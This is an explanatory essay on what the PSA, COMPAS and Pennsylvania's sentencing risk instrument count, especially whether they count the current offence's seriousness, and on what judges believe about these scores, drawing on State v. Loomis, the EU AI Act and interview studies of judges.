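# What judges and other officials think a risk score takes into account

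## What is a risk score, and does it take the seriousness of the crime into account?

A risk score is a number or category, computed from recorded facts about a person, that represents the chance of a specified future event. Courts in the United States use risk scores when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial, how to sentence someone, and how closely to supervise someone on probation or parole. Child welfare agencies, schools and hospitals have their own versions. The scores usually come from a statistical formula that researchers or a company fitted to the records of earlier cases. Most people who read the scores did not help develop the formula, and some have never seen it, but they need some idea of what went into a score to decide what to do with it.

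At a first hearing, the pretrial office's report may rate a defendant as low risk even though the charge is grave, such as an armed robbery that nearly killed the victim. If the formula counted the robbery, the defendant is low risk despite it, and the judge has no reason to raise the estimate of future danger because of the charge. If the formula didn't use the robbery, the score means only that the defendant's age and record resemble those of people who seldom get into trouble again, and the judge still has to weigh what the robbery suggests about future danger. Whether the defendant is released may depend on which of these the judge believes.

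An *input* to a risk score is a fact about the person that the formula uses, such as age or the number of earlier convictions. A *weight* is how much an input moves the score. The *target* is the event that the score predicts, such as a new arrest within two years. A user's *mental model* of the score is what they believe about its inputs, weights and target. It can be right in one respect and wrong in another. For example, a judge may know that a formula uses age but have no idea how heavily.

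The *seriousness of the crime* here means how grave the present charge or its circumstances are. It is separate from the person's past record, though the two are easy to confuse because both concern crime and are in the same file. *Outside information* is anything the judge knows that the formula did not use. A judge makes an *omission error* when she leaves a fact out of her decision because she wrongly believes the score includes it. *Double counting* means adding a fact to the decision when the score already includes it.

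A model is *opaque* to a user who does not know its inputs or weights. This can happen in three ways. The owner may keep the formula secret. The formula may be too complicated for anybody to follow, as with a deep neural network, which passes its data through many layers of calculation. Or the formula may be public and simple, but nobody has shown it to the person who uses the score. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) defines a "black box" by complexity or secrecy alone. That definition is enough for asking whether outsiders can check a model, but the third case also matters for what judges believe. A judge who has never read a published table of points knows no more about how the score is calculated than a judge whose table is a trade secret, although the first judge's problem is much easier to fix.

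A risk formula can reasonably leave out the seriousness of the crime. Judges care about seriousness partly because a graver crime deserves a heavier response, and partly because it may be a sign that the person is dangerous. What a person deserves is irrelevant to a prediction, so seriousness belongs in the formula only if it improves the forecast. If robbery suspects are rearrested no more often than theft suspects of the same age and record, for example, a statistician will drop the charge from the formula. A score that predicts "any new arrest" also doesn't measure how serious the new crime would be, so a judge can't use it to tell how likely a rare but terrible outcome is.

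Whether a risk score uses the current crime therefore has to be checked for each instrument. The three instruments below are used at different stages of a criminal case.

### The Public Safety Assessment

Courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) soon after an arrest, when they decide on release before trial. Its formula is public. Anyone can read it in APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a web page from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the programme behind the instrument. The PSA has nine inputs and three outputs, each output with its own target:

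- *Failure to appear*: the person misses a pretrial hearing and the court responds with a warrant or something similar.
- *New criminal arrest*: the police arrest the person again during pretrial release, whether they take the person into custody or only issue a citation or summons.
- *New violent criminal arrest*: the new arrest is for a violent offence.

The formula gives points for each input and adds them up separately for each output. It converts the totals for failure to appear and new arrest to scales from 1 to 6, where a lower number means a better chance of success. It converts the total for new violent arrest to a "violence flag", which is either present or absent. The table shows which inputs count toward each output. It has eleven rows because two of them combine facts from other rows.

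| Input | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at current arrest | | yes | |
| Current violent offence | | | yes |
| Current violent offence, and aged 20 or younger | | | yes |
| Pending charge at the time of the arrest | yes | yes | yes |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | | yes | |
| Prior felony conviction | | yes | |
| Prior conviction of either sort | yes | | yes |
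| Prior violent conviction | | yes | yes |
| Failure to appear in the past two years | yes | yes | |
| Failure to appear more than two years ago | yes | | |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | | yes | |

The current charge affects only the violence flag, and only according to whether the offence counts as violent. A current violent offence adds 2 points towards the flag, or 3 if the defendant was under 21 at the arrest, out of a maximum of 7, according to *PSA Scoring Grids*, a summary from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. A killing and a much less serious assault add the same points if both meet the definition of "current violent offense" in APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022). A nonviolent charge adds no points, whether it is for a ten-million-dollar fraud or for shoplifting a coat.

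A 35-year-old man charged with murder, for example, gets zero points for failure to appear and zero for new arrest if he has no record, no pending charge and no missed hearings. That gives him the lowest score on both six-point scales. He gets 2 of a possible 7 points toward the violence flag. A shoplifter of the same age with the same clean record gets identical scores on both scales. A 22-year-old shoplifter does worse than the murder suspect on new arrest, because being under 23 adds 2 points.

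A judge can see some of this in a PSA report. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires the local agency to print the person's result for each of the nine inputs next to the three scores, and forbids it to merge the scores into one. The report therefore shows that "current violent offence" is an input, and the public web page shows how many points it adds and to which score. A judge who has not looked there may know all nine results and still misunderstand how they are weighted.

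Another step comes between the scores and the recommendation a judge reads. APPR requires every jurisdiction to develop a local policy, which it calls a Release Conditions Matrix, that matches the scores to conditions of release. The policy may suggest no conditions, or conditions such as a phone call before each hearing or regular meetings with an officer. Many places call this policy the *decision-making framework*. In its simplest form, it is a grid in which the failure-to-appear score determines the row, the new-arrest score determines the column, and the cell lists the suggested conditions. But a jurisdiction can add rules about the charge, which apply after the scores and separately from them. In New Jersey, a murder charge produces a recommendation of "no release" whatever the scores are. A New Jersey judge would therefore see a recommendation to keep the 35-year-old man in the example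 above in jail, even though he has the best possible result on both scales.

The scores and the recommendation appear on the same report, but the scores hardly depend on the charge, while the recommendation can depend on it entirely. A New Jersey judge who thinks that "the PSA has already dealt with the murder charge" is therefore wrong about the scores and right about the recommendation. If she lowers her opinion of the defendant further because of the charge, she corrects an omission if she starts from the scores, but counts the charge twice if she starts from the recommendation. Where the grid has no charge rules, the same adjustment would double count only the violent-offence marker.

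New Jersey uses the PSA statewide, and Salt Lake County, Utah, describes it on its *Public Safety Assessment* page as a tool to assist judges. Policy Research Associates' *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) tested how well the failure-to-appear and new-arrest scores predicted those outcomes in a South Dakota county, and whether the predictions differed by race and gender. APPR keeps a map of the other states and counties that have adopted the PSA.

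### COMPAS

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) was first developed in 1998 by Northpointe, a company that now trades as equivant and sells it to courts, probation departments and prisons. It contains many scales. Some describe a person's needs, such as housing or treatment for drug use, so that an officer can plan supervision. Others make predictions, and the two that have drawn the most attention are the general recidivism scale and the violent recidivism scale. According to Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), the general scale predicts a new misdemeanour or felony offence within two years of the assessment, and the violent scale predicts a new offence against a person.

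The calculation runs in stages. An officer fills in a questionnaire from the person's file and from an interview. The software groups the answers into subscales, such as "History of Violence". It multiplies each subscale by a weight, does the same with the person's current age and age at first arrest, and adds everything up. For the violent scale, the guide prints this equation (rearranged slightly here):

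*violent score* = −*w* × age − *w* × age at first arrest + *w* × history of violence + *w* × vocation and education problems + *w* × history of noncompliance

The guide shows every weight in the formula as the letter *w* and gives no values. The minus signs mean the score falls as a person gets older. "Noncompliance" refers to earlier failures on probation, parole or pretrial release. For the general scale, the company's documents list the same two ages, along with subscales for criminal involvement (the number of past arrests and sentences), vocation and education, and drug problems.

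The software then converts the raw sum to a decile, a rank from 1 to 10 against a comparison group the agency has chosen. Deciles 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. A "low" label is therefore a ranking relative to other people in the criminal justice system, not a probability. The same answers can produce a different decile if the agency chooses a different comparison group.

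None of the inputs described so far is the current crime. Rudin wrote in 2018 that COMPAS "does not depend on the seriousness of the current crime", so the judge has to combine the score with the seriousness of the crime by hand. She added that many judges may not know this, which was a conjecture. Her statement about the formula is easier to check, since the company behind COMPAS has written about it.

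In a passage of the 2012 guide headed "Why Is the Current Offense Not Included in the Risk Score?", Northpointe concedes that a low violence score for someone who has just committed a violent offence "may appear counterintuitive and be a source of confusion". It explains that a history of violence strongly predicts later violence, but that in the company's research the current violent offence did not help to predict violent recidivism in general. It suggests that the type of crime may still be grounds for an override, in which the officer sets a different supervision level and records why. Overall, the company expects staff to disagree with the computed risk in about one case in ten.

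So far Rudin is right, but an older document from the same company is inconsistent. Northpointe's *Measurement & Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) mentions "arrest for a current assaultive offense" in its description of the violent scale and names current violence as one of the scale's central themes. The list of inputs directly below that description includes only history of violence, history of noncompliance, vocation and education. Current violence is a separate scale, built from the current charges, whether they involve family violence, and whether the most serious is a misdemeanour, a non-violent felony or a violent felony. The description may be left over from an earlier version of the formula, though that is a guess. The item list, the later equation and the explicit 2012 passage all agree, and together they outweigh one loosely worded description. But an officer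 who read only the manufacturer's description in 2009 would have believed that the violent scale counted current violence.

Other official papers could lead readers to the same belief. The US Justice Department's sheet on the product, the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)*, lists "General Recidivism" as the predicted outcome and "Current charge" among the domains the instrument covers. Both entries are accurate, but the questions about the current charge are not there for the recidivism scales. A sample printout, Northpointe's *COMPAS Risk Assessment*, has a bar for "Violence" under overall risk and, further down, a bar for "Current Violence" among the criminal history factors. Nothing in the layout shows that the "Violence" score is calculated without the "Current Violence" score.

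The current case also affects the scores in small ways. The noncompliance subscale includes a question about whether the person was on probation or parole at the time of the current offence, so the violent score can rise because of when the crime happened, whatever the crime was. The criminal involvement subscale includes a question about how many times a court has sent the person to prison, with the instruction "include current". Someone assessed after arriving in prison for a serious crime would therefore have one more commitment counted on the general scale than if they had been assessed before sentencing. That extra commitment reflects the seriousness of the crime only faintly at best, and it would not yet exist at the sentencing hearing.

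Other COMPAS scales have different inputs. Northpointe built a separate scale for pretrial release, which Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS-II Factsheet* (2019) traces to a sample of 2,831 felony defendants in Kent County, Michigan. Northpointe drew the candidate items for this scale from earlier pretrial research, and it lists current charges first among the factors that research had found predictive. So although the general and violent recidivism scales do not use the current crime, the same can't be assumed of every scale sold under the COMPAS name.

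The company makes two exceptions to its reason for leaving the crime out. In its guide, it acknowledges that details of the present offence are very predictive for domestic assault and sexual assault, and it recommends separate instruments made for those offences. New York's Division of Criminal Justice Services found a further complication when it tested the version of COMPAS that the state's probation departments use. The recidivism scale somewhat underestimated re-arrest for certain Penal Law cases and substantially overestimated it for cases under the Vehicle and Traffic Law, which covers drunk driving. In New York, then, the kind of case helped predict re-arrest in a way the scale had not captured. This does not contradict the company, because its claim was about violent offences and violent recidivism, and a traffic case differs from a burglary in kind as well as in gravity. But the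 finding that the current offence does not matter holds for one predicted outcome and may not hold for others.

The exclusion is well documented, but on the company's word, and no outsider has confirmed it by recomputing a score. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) describes the nearest attempt, which tried to rebuild the formula from the records of Broward County, Florida. The researchers had all the questionnaire items for criminal involvement and most of those for violence and noncompliance, but none for education, work or drug use. Their data did not fit the guide's equation, because the score seemed to vary with age along a curve and not a straight line (a point that later fed into the dispute over race and age in COMPAS). *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020)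 quotes the company's reply that the guide is a "clearly informal description" for practitioners and was never a technical specification. If the equation is informal about age, the guide may be informal about other things too. Still, leaving out the shape of a curve is different from denying an input that exists, and the guide devotes a whole passage to explaining why the seriousness of the crime is not an input.

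The company also disputes that its product is secret. Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, writing for Northpointe in the same exchange, maintained that every agency that uses the instruments "already has full access to all risk variables, logic, scoring processes". Rudin and colleagues replied that "the agency" does not include the person being scored. A probation department's access also does not give the formula to the judge who reads its report.

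#### Why 137 questions do not make 137 inputs

Much of the confusion over what COMPAS uses comes from the length of its questionnaire. It has 137 items, on subjects from arrests to boredom, neighbourhood gangs and whether the person's mother was ever arrested. A judge who knows how much the officer asked could reasonably assume that the score reflects all of it, including the present offence. Rudin wrote in 2018 that the computation requires more than 130 factors. In January of that year, an article in the journal *Science Advances* described COMPAS as a model with 137 inputs. The company, equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the items serve the needs scales and that the risk assessment "has six inputs only".

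Six and 137 are counts of different things. The company counts a whole subscale as one input, while its critics were counting questions. Rudin and colleagues later worked through the documentation and tallied the questions behind each subscale:

| Subscale | Questions | Feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | 4 | general scale |
| Substance abuse | 10 | general scale |
| Vocation and education | 12 | both scales |
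| History of noncompliance | 5 | violent scale |
| History of violence | 9 | violent scale |

Each scale therefore uses 26 questions plus the two ages, and together the two scales use at most 40 of the 137 questions. (The company's figure of six is a little puzzling, because the company's statement doesn't list them and the guide's equation for the violent scale has five terms.) The rest of the questionnaire, including the whole "Current Violence" scale, has no effect on either score.

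The difference matters when estimating how many risk scores could be wrong because of typing errors. Rudin argued that if officers mistype 1% of the answers, more than half of all questionnaires will contain at least one error. With 130 items, the share is about 73%. But only errors in the relevant questions can change a risk score, and with 26 of those, the chance of at least one error is about 23%. That is less than a third of the figure for the full questionnaire, but it still puts many scores in doubt.

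A short list of inputs can still produce scores that surprise people who know the case. Northpointe's guide describes an imaginary man of 51 with earlier arrests for assault, domestic violence, a violent property offence and a weapons offence. His history of violence is in the top decile, but his violent recidivism score is in the third decile because he is middle-aged and was 33 at his first arrest. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, his score would be in the eighth decile. A judge who knows every input can still be wrong about such a man by misjudging how much each input counts, especially age.

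The public records that give a date for COMPAS use are older than those for the PSA. They name New York's probation departments, Wisconsin's courts and Broward County as users. Rudin and colleagues reported in 2020 that Broward County made pretrial release decisions with a score meant for parole, which would mean that even a well-informed judge's understanding of the score did not match the one being used. These documents do not show which of those places still relied on the general and violent scales in 2025 or 2026.

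### Pennsylvania's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument

Pennsylvania's instrument is used after conviction, later than the PSA, and unlike the COMPAS recidivism scales it uses the present offence. The state's sentencing commission developed it, and the Pennsylvania Code lists its seven factors: age, gender, the number of prior convictions, the type of offence in those prior convictions, the type of offence in the current conviction, whether there are multiple current convictions, and any juvenile adjudication (the juvenile court's equivalent of a conviction). Each factor adds points to a total between 0 and 18, which is meant to predict recidivism in general. The commission had also planned a scale for crimes against a person, but the Pennsylvania Bulletin for 2019 records its proposal to drop that scale and keep the general one.

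Two of the seven factors thus concern the present case, but they may not capture the seriousness of the crime. The points for an offence type depend on how often people convicted of that type of offence went on to reoffend, so a petty crime that people tend to repeat could well get more points than a terrible one that they seldom repeat. The type also doesn't reflect the circumstances, such as how badly the victim suffered. Under Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument recommendation-general*, the calculation starts from the most serious conviction offence in the proceeding. Seriousness therefore determines which of several offences supplies the type, but the points then depend only on that type.

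Pennsylvania accounts for the seriousness of the crime, including harm to the victim, in its sentencing guideline ranges rather than in the risk score. The guidelines rank offences by an offence gravity score, and the research list on the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Risk Assessment* page includes a 2016 study that validated the risk instrument separately for each level of that score. Pennsylvania Code's *Sentencing Guidelines, 8th Edition* (2024) sets more severe ranges for people who had or used a deadly weapon, or who inflicted substantial harm.

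The judge would not see the risk score in any case. The instrument leads to no further recommendation for an offender in the middle of the scale. For an offender at either end, the sentencing form carries the note "Additional Information Recommended", and the rules forbid any information on the risk category. Because the note is the same at both ends, the judge learns that the case is unusual and that a fuller report would help, but not whether the risk is high or low. Hiding the score prevents judges from misreading it, but they can still misread the note. A judge who sees it on the form of someone convicted of a brutal assault may take it as a warning about danger, when it could equally mean that the man scored low.

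According to Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument standards*, judges and practitioners had six months of training from January 2020, and courts were to use the instrument from 1 July 2020 in cases other than drunk driving. The Code still contained the rule on the form's note in December 2024, after the new edition of the guidelines came out, so the instrument was very probably still in place at the start of 2025.

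### One belief, several instruments

Suppose a judge has learned, correctly, that the COMPAS violence score does not reflect the present offence, so she routinely adjusts it upward when the crime is violent. If she then sits in a bail court that uses the PSA, the same adjustment is sound for the failure-to-appear and new-arrest scores. For the violence flag, it double counts the offence a little, and it may double count it a lot if the local framework has a rule for the charge. If she moves to a sentencing court in Pennsylvania, the type of offence already affects the points, the guidelines already account for the weapon and the injury, and there is no visible score to adjust.

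The reverse belief, that a risk assessment accounts for the seriousness of the crime, is just as unreliable when a judge carries it from one system to another. A judge who has worked with a framework like New Jersey's, where a murder charge settles the recommendation, has good grounds for believing it. If she applies the same belief to a COMPAS report, she makes an omission error, because she thinks the score includes the seriousness of the crime when it doesn't. A bar labelled "Current Violence" on the same report gives her no reason to doubt her belief.

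## What are judges told about a score, and what do they believe about it?

Sentencing judges in Wisconsin receive COMPAS scores attached to the presentence investigation report, a background report on a convicted person that a court orders before sentencing. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court had to decide whether a judge may use those scores when the company that sells them will not disclose how it calculates them. The opinion records what one judge was shown and how he used it.

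### What the judge saw in the Loomis case

Prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, and they charged him with five offences. Loomis denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two of the less severe charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three, but the plea agreement allowed the judge to "read them in", that is, consider them when choosing a sentence within the maximum for the two convictions. The judge, Scott Horne, found the prosecutors' account of the shooting more consistent with the facts than Loomis's and gave it more weight.

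Loomis's COMPAS report showed three bars on a scale from one to ten, for pretrial risk, general recidivism and violent recidivism. He was high on all three. The report also listed 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, showing, for instance, that he had twelve earlier arrests and had been returned to custody from parole at least five times. The presentence report explained that the scores compare a person with a group of similar people. It also included a Department of Corrections warning that the scores are not meant for deciding whether to incarcerate someone or how severe the sentence should be. The prosecutor still asked the judge to use them in choosing the sentence.

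Horne ruled out probation. He gave Loomis four years for fleeing the officer, two in confinement and two under supervision in the community. He added seven years for taking the car, four in confinement and three under supervision, to be served after the first sentence. The total was eleven years, six of them in confinement, and the maximum was seventeen and a half.

The judge's reasons were the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and record on supervision, and the risk assessment. It is hard to tell from this what he thought the scores took into account. He may have listed the seriousness of the crime separately because he knew the scores left it out. But he would also have listed it separately if he cared about it only because a more serious crime deserves more punishment, whatever he believed about the formula.

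Horne also listed Loomis's history as a separate reason, although the scores already included it. At a later hearing he said that the high scores had reinforced his view of the case and that he would have passed the same sentence without them. But a score based largely on a man's arrests and failures on parole will usually match the view of a judge who has just read about them, so the match adds less support than it seems to. The Wisconsin Supreme Court described Horne's other reasons as independent of the scores and did not discuss the overlap.

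### The trade secret

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued, in part, that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information and could not check the accuracy of a score whose calculation was secret. Northpointe regarded COMPAS as a trade secret and did not disclose how it determined the scores or weighed the factors.

The court agreed that Loomis could not examine how his scores were calculated. It replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers, dispute the scores with other evidence, and see the same report as the judge. Having the same report is a fair response to a defendant who complains that the judge knows more than he does, but it doesn't help the judge understand the scores. Someone can confirm that every answer is correct and still not know which answers affect a score, or by how much.

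Citing the 2015 edition of Northpointe's guide, the justices wrote that the risk scores rest mostly on criminal history and make limited use of facts that can change, such as criminal associates and substance abuse. But the formulas Northpointe had described for the general and violent recidivism scales do not include criminal associates. They do include age, education and work, which the court's summary leaves out. The guide may have been describing several scales at once, but a judge who relied on this summary would have a partly wrong list of what goes into the scores.

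The use of gender was even less clear. Loomis argued that the formula treated being male as a risk factor. The State argued that the Department of Corrections used the same assessment for everyone and then compared men with men and women with women. The court held that taking gender into account made the scores more accurate and did not violate Loomis's rights, but it never established whether gender was an input or only determined the comparison group.

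Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". At the hearing, the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. She thought the court "needed all the help it could get", but the majority had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief about the product and gave no reason.

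### The warnings that the court required

The court let the sentence stand and allowed judges to go on using COMPAS, with limits. A judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. Nor may the scores be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence. Every presentence report with COMPAS scores has to carry a written notice of these limits, together with five cautions:

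- The company has invoked its property rights to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors and determines the scores.
- The scores come from data about groups, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk.
- The scores compare defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
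- The developers intended COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

None of the five cautions names an input to the scores or a fact they leave out. A judge learns from the first caution that there is something she doesn't know, but not that the general and violent scales leave out the seriousness of the current crime, although Northpointe had explained this to practitioners in its 2012 guide.

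This limits how much the cautions can help. A judge who reads that studies "have raised questions" may trust every score a little less, but she still can't tell whether a score is likely to be too low for the case in front of her, or what she needs to add.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court quoted the Department of Corrections' answers to frequently asked questions about COMPAS to illustrate the trouble with group data. The Department explained that someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested early and has failed on supervision will score medium or high for violence even with no violent offence on record. That explanation names four things that raise the score, and it corrects the natural assumption that a high score for "violence" on the chart means a violent record. The required caution is less specific, repeating the general point about groups but omitting the four factors.

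The court added that officials should update the notice as evidence came in, so the wording on a Wisconsin report today may differ. It also conceded that Horne had not known of the cautions when he sentenced Loomis, but thought this did not matter because he had given the scores little or no weight.

### The duty to inform users in the European Union

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) imposes a broader duty. Systems it classes as high-risk include some that law enforcement authorities use to assess how likely a person is to offend or reoffend, and some that help judges interpret facts and apply the law to them. Under Article 13, the supplier of a high-risk system must give its users instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, its limitations and, "when appropriate", specifications for the input data. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system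 must be able to understand its capacities and limits, and to stay aware that they may be tempted to rely on it too much.

The clause on input data would bring a judge closer to knowing what a score contains than anything in the Wisconsin notice does. But the supplier must give the instructions to the "deployer", the authority that uses the system, and the judge may never see them. The Act also does not expressly require the supplier to list relevant facts that the system leaves out. EU lawmakers have postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so no court has yet had to work under them.

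### What a conjecture and a survey can show about belief

Judges may well not know that COMPAS ignores the present crime, since official notices don't tell them. Rudin argued that opaque models are hard to combine with outside information. The circumstances of a crime may be much worse than the charge suggests, and a judge who cannot see the formula has trouble working out how much to raise the estimated risk because of those circumstances. She then wrote that "it is possible that many judges do not know" that COMPAS leaves this adjustment to them. She cited no survey or interviews for this.

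The Loomis opinion makes her conjecture more plausible, since even the state's highest court could not get a clear account of the product, but it doesn't confirm it. A judge who hasn't been told whether the score includes the present crime may assume that it does, may assume that it doesn't, or may never have thought about the question. Only a judge who assumes that it does would make the omission error by leaving the crime out of her own estimate of risk.

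There has been little evidence to decide between these possibilities. Garrett and Monahan (2019), in *Judging Risk*, an article for judges, noted how little anyone knew about the way judges use risk assessments in practice. Monahan, Metz and Garrett (2018), in *Judicial Appraisals of Risk Assessment in Sentencing*, had already surveyed a population sample of judges in Virginia. That state had gone furthest in requiring risk assessment by law, in its case for certain drug and property offenders. Of the judges who answered, 29% called themselves very familiar with the instrument, 22% called themselves unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it, and about half were somewhere in between.

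A strong majority of the same judges agreed that sentencing in these cases should take the risk of reoffending into account. Many of those judges must therefore have been less than very familiar with the instrument that measured that risk.

Judges' ratings of their own familiarity are a weak measure of how well they know the inputs, though. A judge who sees the form every week may call herself very familiar with it without having learned how the points add up. Another may have read the scoring rules once and tick only "slightly familiar". A good number of judges in the survey admitted to knowing little, but their answers don't reveal what they assumed instead.

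Interviews in the same state lead to a similar conclusion. In *Risk and Resources*, Metz, Monahan and colleagues (2019) studied how Virginia judges sentence low-level offences. They reported that some judges knew of the instrument's benefits and embraced them, while others lacked any knowledge of its function and empirical basis. That is a stronger finding than a low self-rating, because the researchers judged the knowledge themselves. But a judge who doesn't know what the instrument is for or what research supports it could still guess the inputs correctly from the form.

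### Thirteen of fifteen judges in Pennsylvania

The most detailed account of judges' mistakes comes from Pennsylvania, whose instrument shows the judge only a note and no score. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five counties, along with probation officers and present and former staff of the state's sentencing commission. The interviews with judges usually lasted a little under an hour. All but two of the 15 revealed some misconception about the instrument. The examples she gives are these:

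| What a judge believed | What was the case |
|---|---|
| The instrument shows judges a risk score | It shows a short note, or "NA" |
| It applies to drunk-driving cases | It does not |
| The judge has to do something to produce the assessment | It appears automatically on the sentencing guideline form |
| It is not in use in the judge's county | It was in use across the state |
| It is biased in favour of sex offenders | Pruss calls this factually inaccurate |

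The judge who doubted that the county used the instrument called a supervising judge during the interview to check. Several others asked Pruss to show them where the recommendation appeared on the form. One had wondered whether the recommendation would arrive by email, as a news post or as "a winter weather alert".

Most of these mistakes concern what the instrument displays and when it applies. Only the last, that the formula favours sex offenders, comes close to being about the inputs, because it involves some idea of how the formula treats a type of offence. Two judges seem to have known that age is one of the seven factors. They complained that it was an unfair sign of future crime, since the police tend to stop members of minorities at a younger age. Nobody in the study is reported as believing that the instrument measured how serious the present crime was, but Pruss's interview guide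 had no question that would have brought out such a belief. She asked how judges first heard of the instrument, what training they had, where the result appeared and what they did with it.

Some judges may have been remembering an earlier design. The draft version showed the judge a risk score and where the defendant stood relative to other people. The commission removed both after years of public criticism, so a judge who had followed the debate in 2018 could easily have believed in 2022 that the form contained a score. The commission also changed what the instrument predicts from a new arrest to a new conviction. One judge worried that the instrument could be prejudicial to minorities because of their historically higher arrest rates. That worry fits the draft better than the final version, although convictions also begin with arrests. In some counties the presentence report contains a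 different and more detailed risk assessment, the Ohio Risk Assessment System, and a judge could confuse the two. Pruss does not test these explanations, but all of them would produce sincere and reasonable mistakes.

Training did little to prevent these misunderstandings. The commission's staff told Pruss that the start of the pandemic had derailed their information campaign. One judge talked to her while attending an online continuing judicial education session in the background. A chief probation officer said that judges had not really understood the risk assessments already in their presentence reports either. Some judges wanted to know more, and one asked to see how the instrument arrived at its result ("Show me the math").

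The figure of thirteen in fifteen can't be generalized to all of Pennsylvania's judges. Pruss approached 86 judges and 17% agreed to talk, some of them on the recommendation of judges she had already interviewed. She thinks the volunteers probably knew more about risk assessment than most judges, and some judges declined because they knew so little about the instrument, so misconceptions could be even more common among the judges she didn't interview. But "some degree of misconception" is a broad category that includes both a judge who was wrong about drunk-driving cases and one who had never heard of the instrument.

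### The judge who read "new" as "present"

The closest evidence about an input comes from judges who were thinking aloud. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022) reports on eight state judges who worked through invented pretrial cases over video, an average of 4.4 each, and described their reasoning as they went. All eight sat in districts that use the Public Safety Assessment, and they averaged more than 16 years on the bench. For each defendant they saw the charge, the nine risk factors, the scores and the decision-making framework's recommendation. The study mainly tested a form of explanation that the researchers added afterwards, but the judges' first decisions, before any explanation, show how they read an ordinary report.

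In one case, a defendant aged 20 or younger with no criminal history scored 2 out of 6 for "new criminal activity", the study's name for the new-arrest score. The judge objected that the man had "only got the one charge" and asked how that could fit a score for new criminal activity "based on the actual charge".

The score predicts a later arrest, and the present charge adds nothing to it. The man had no record, so his youth alone raised his score from 1 to 2. The judge seems to have taken "new criminal activity" to mean the activity that had brought the man to court. On that reading, the score counts or grades the present charge, and a 2 for a single charge makes no sense. Yacoby and colleagues read the remark a little differently. They think the judge was troubled that someone with no criminal history could score above the minimum, and they suggest the man's age as the likely reason for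 the score. Both readings may be right, since a judge who knew that youth adds points would not have been puzzled by the 2.

If the first reading is correct, this judge was wrong about the target and therefore about an input. No other judge in these studies apparently believed that a score reflected the present charge when it did not, which is the direction of error that Rudin had in mind. But this judge cited the score as an example of what was wrong with the PSA, rather than leaving the charge out of the decision on the ground that the score had covered it. A false belief about an input can thus lead a judge to distrust a score as well as to rely on it.

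Other judges in the study treated the charge as something they had to weigh themselves. They tended to look first at whether it was a felony or a misdemeanour and whether the report flagged violence. One said that people accused of sexual offences would probably stay in jail on a high bond even if the PSA report recommended release. Another considered the instrument "totally, totally not valid for domestic violence cases", and said that its recommendations sometimes looked badly wrong given everything else the judges knew. Apparently, these judges do not believe that the instrument already accounts for the seriousness of the crime.

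The judges' remarks don't show whether they knew the scoring rules or simply distrusted the result. They were often disagreeing with the recommendation rather than the scores, and some local frameworks adjust the recommendation for the charge. The invented cases could not have settled the question either, because they included only defendants charged with non-violent crimes, so no judge had to decide what to do with a low score for someone accused of a serious violent crime. The judges' remarks about sexual and domestic violence came from their general practice.

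One judge left the training with a different misconception, that judges should defer to the PSA because researchers were testing how well it worked. A member of the research team who had attended the training recalled the trainers saying that judges kept full discretion, but that nobody could evaluate the instrument if judges never followed it. A judge can therefore hear correct information in person from the people responsible for the instrument and still infer a stronger rule than they intended.

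None of these studies asked judges directly which facts about a person a given score uses. The Virginia survey measured how familiar judges felt with their instrument. Pruss noted misconceptions that came up while she was asking about other things, and Yacoby and colleagues recorded what judges happened to say while considering a case. The newest study dates from 2023. None of the judges in these studies was answering questions about COMPAS, so Rudin's claim that *many* judges do not know that COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the crime remains a conjecture.

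### Judges who ignore the score

A false belief about a score does little harm if the judge ignores the score, and many judges say they do. In Pennsylvania, only two of the 15 judges regularly consulted the instrument, and neither could remember it affecting their decision to order a fuller report. Five called it "useless" or "worthless". The sentencing commission's own figures are consistent with these accounts, since judges ordered presentence reports about as often after the instrument was introduced as before.

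Pruss attributes this less to distrust of algorithms than to the judges' existing habits about ordering reports. Most of the judges liked the idea of using data, and a few were enthusiastic about other risk assessments. But this one advised them to order a report, and some already ordered one after every trial while others almost never did. Nearly half did not find the reports helpful.

Her finding does not easily apply to other instruments. Pennsylvania's judges ignored a two-word note, whereas a judge with a COMPAS chart or a PSA report sees bars, numbers or a recommended set of conditions, which provide more information to use or misunderstand. Even so, one Pennsylvania judge said that people know the note comes from the risk tool and may take it as a sign of danger.

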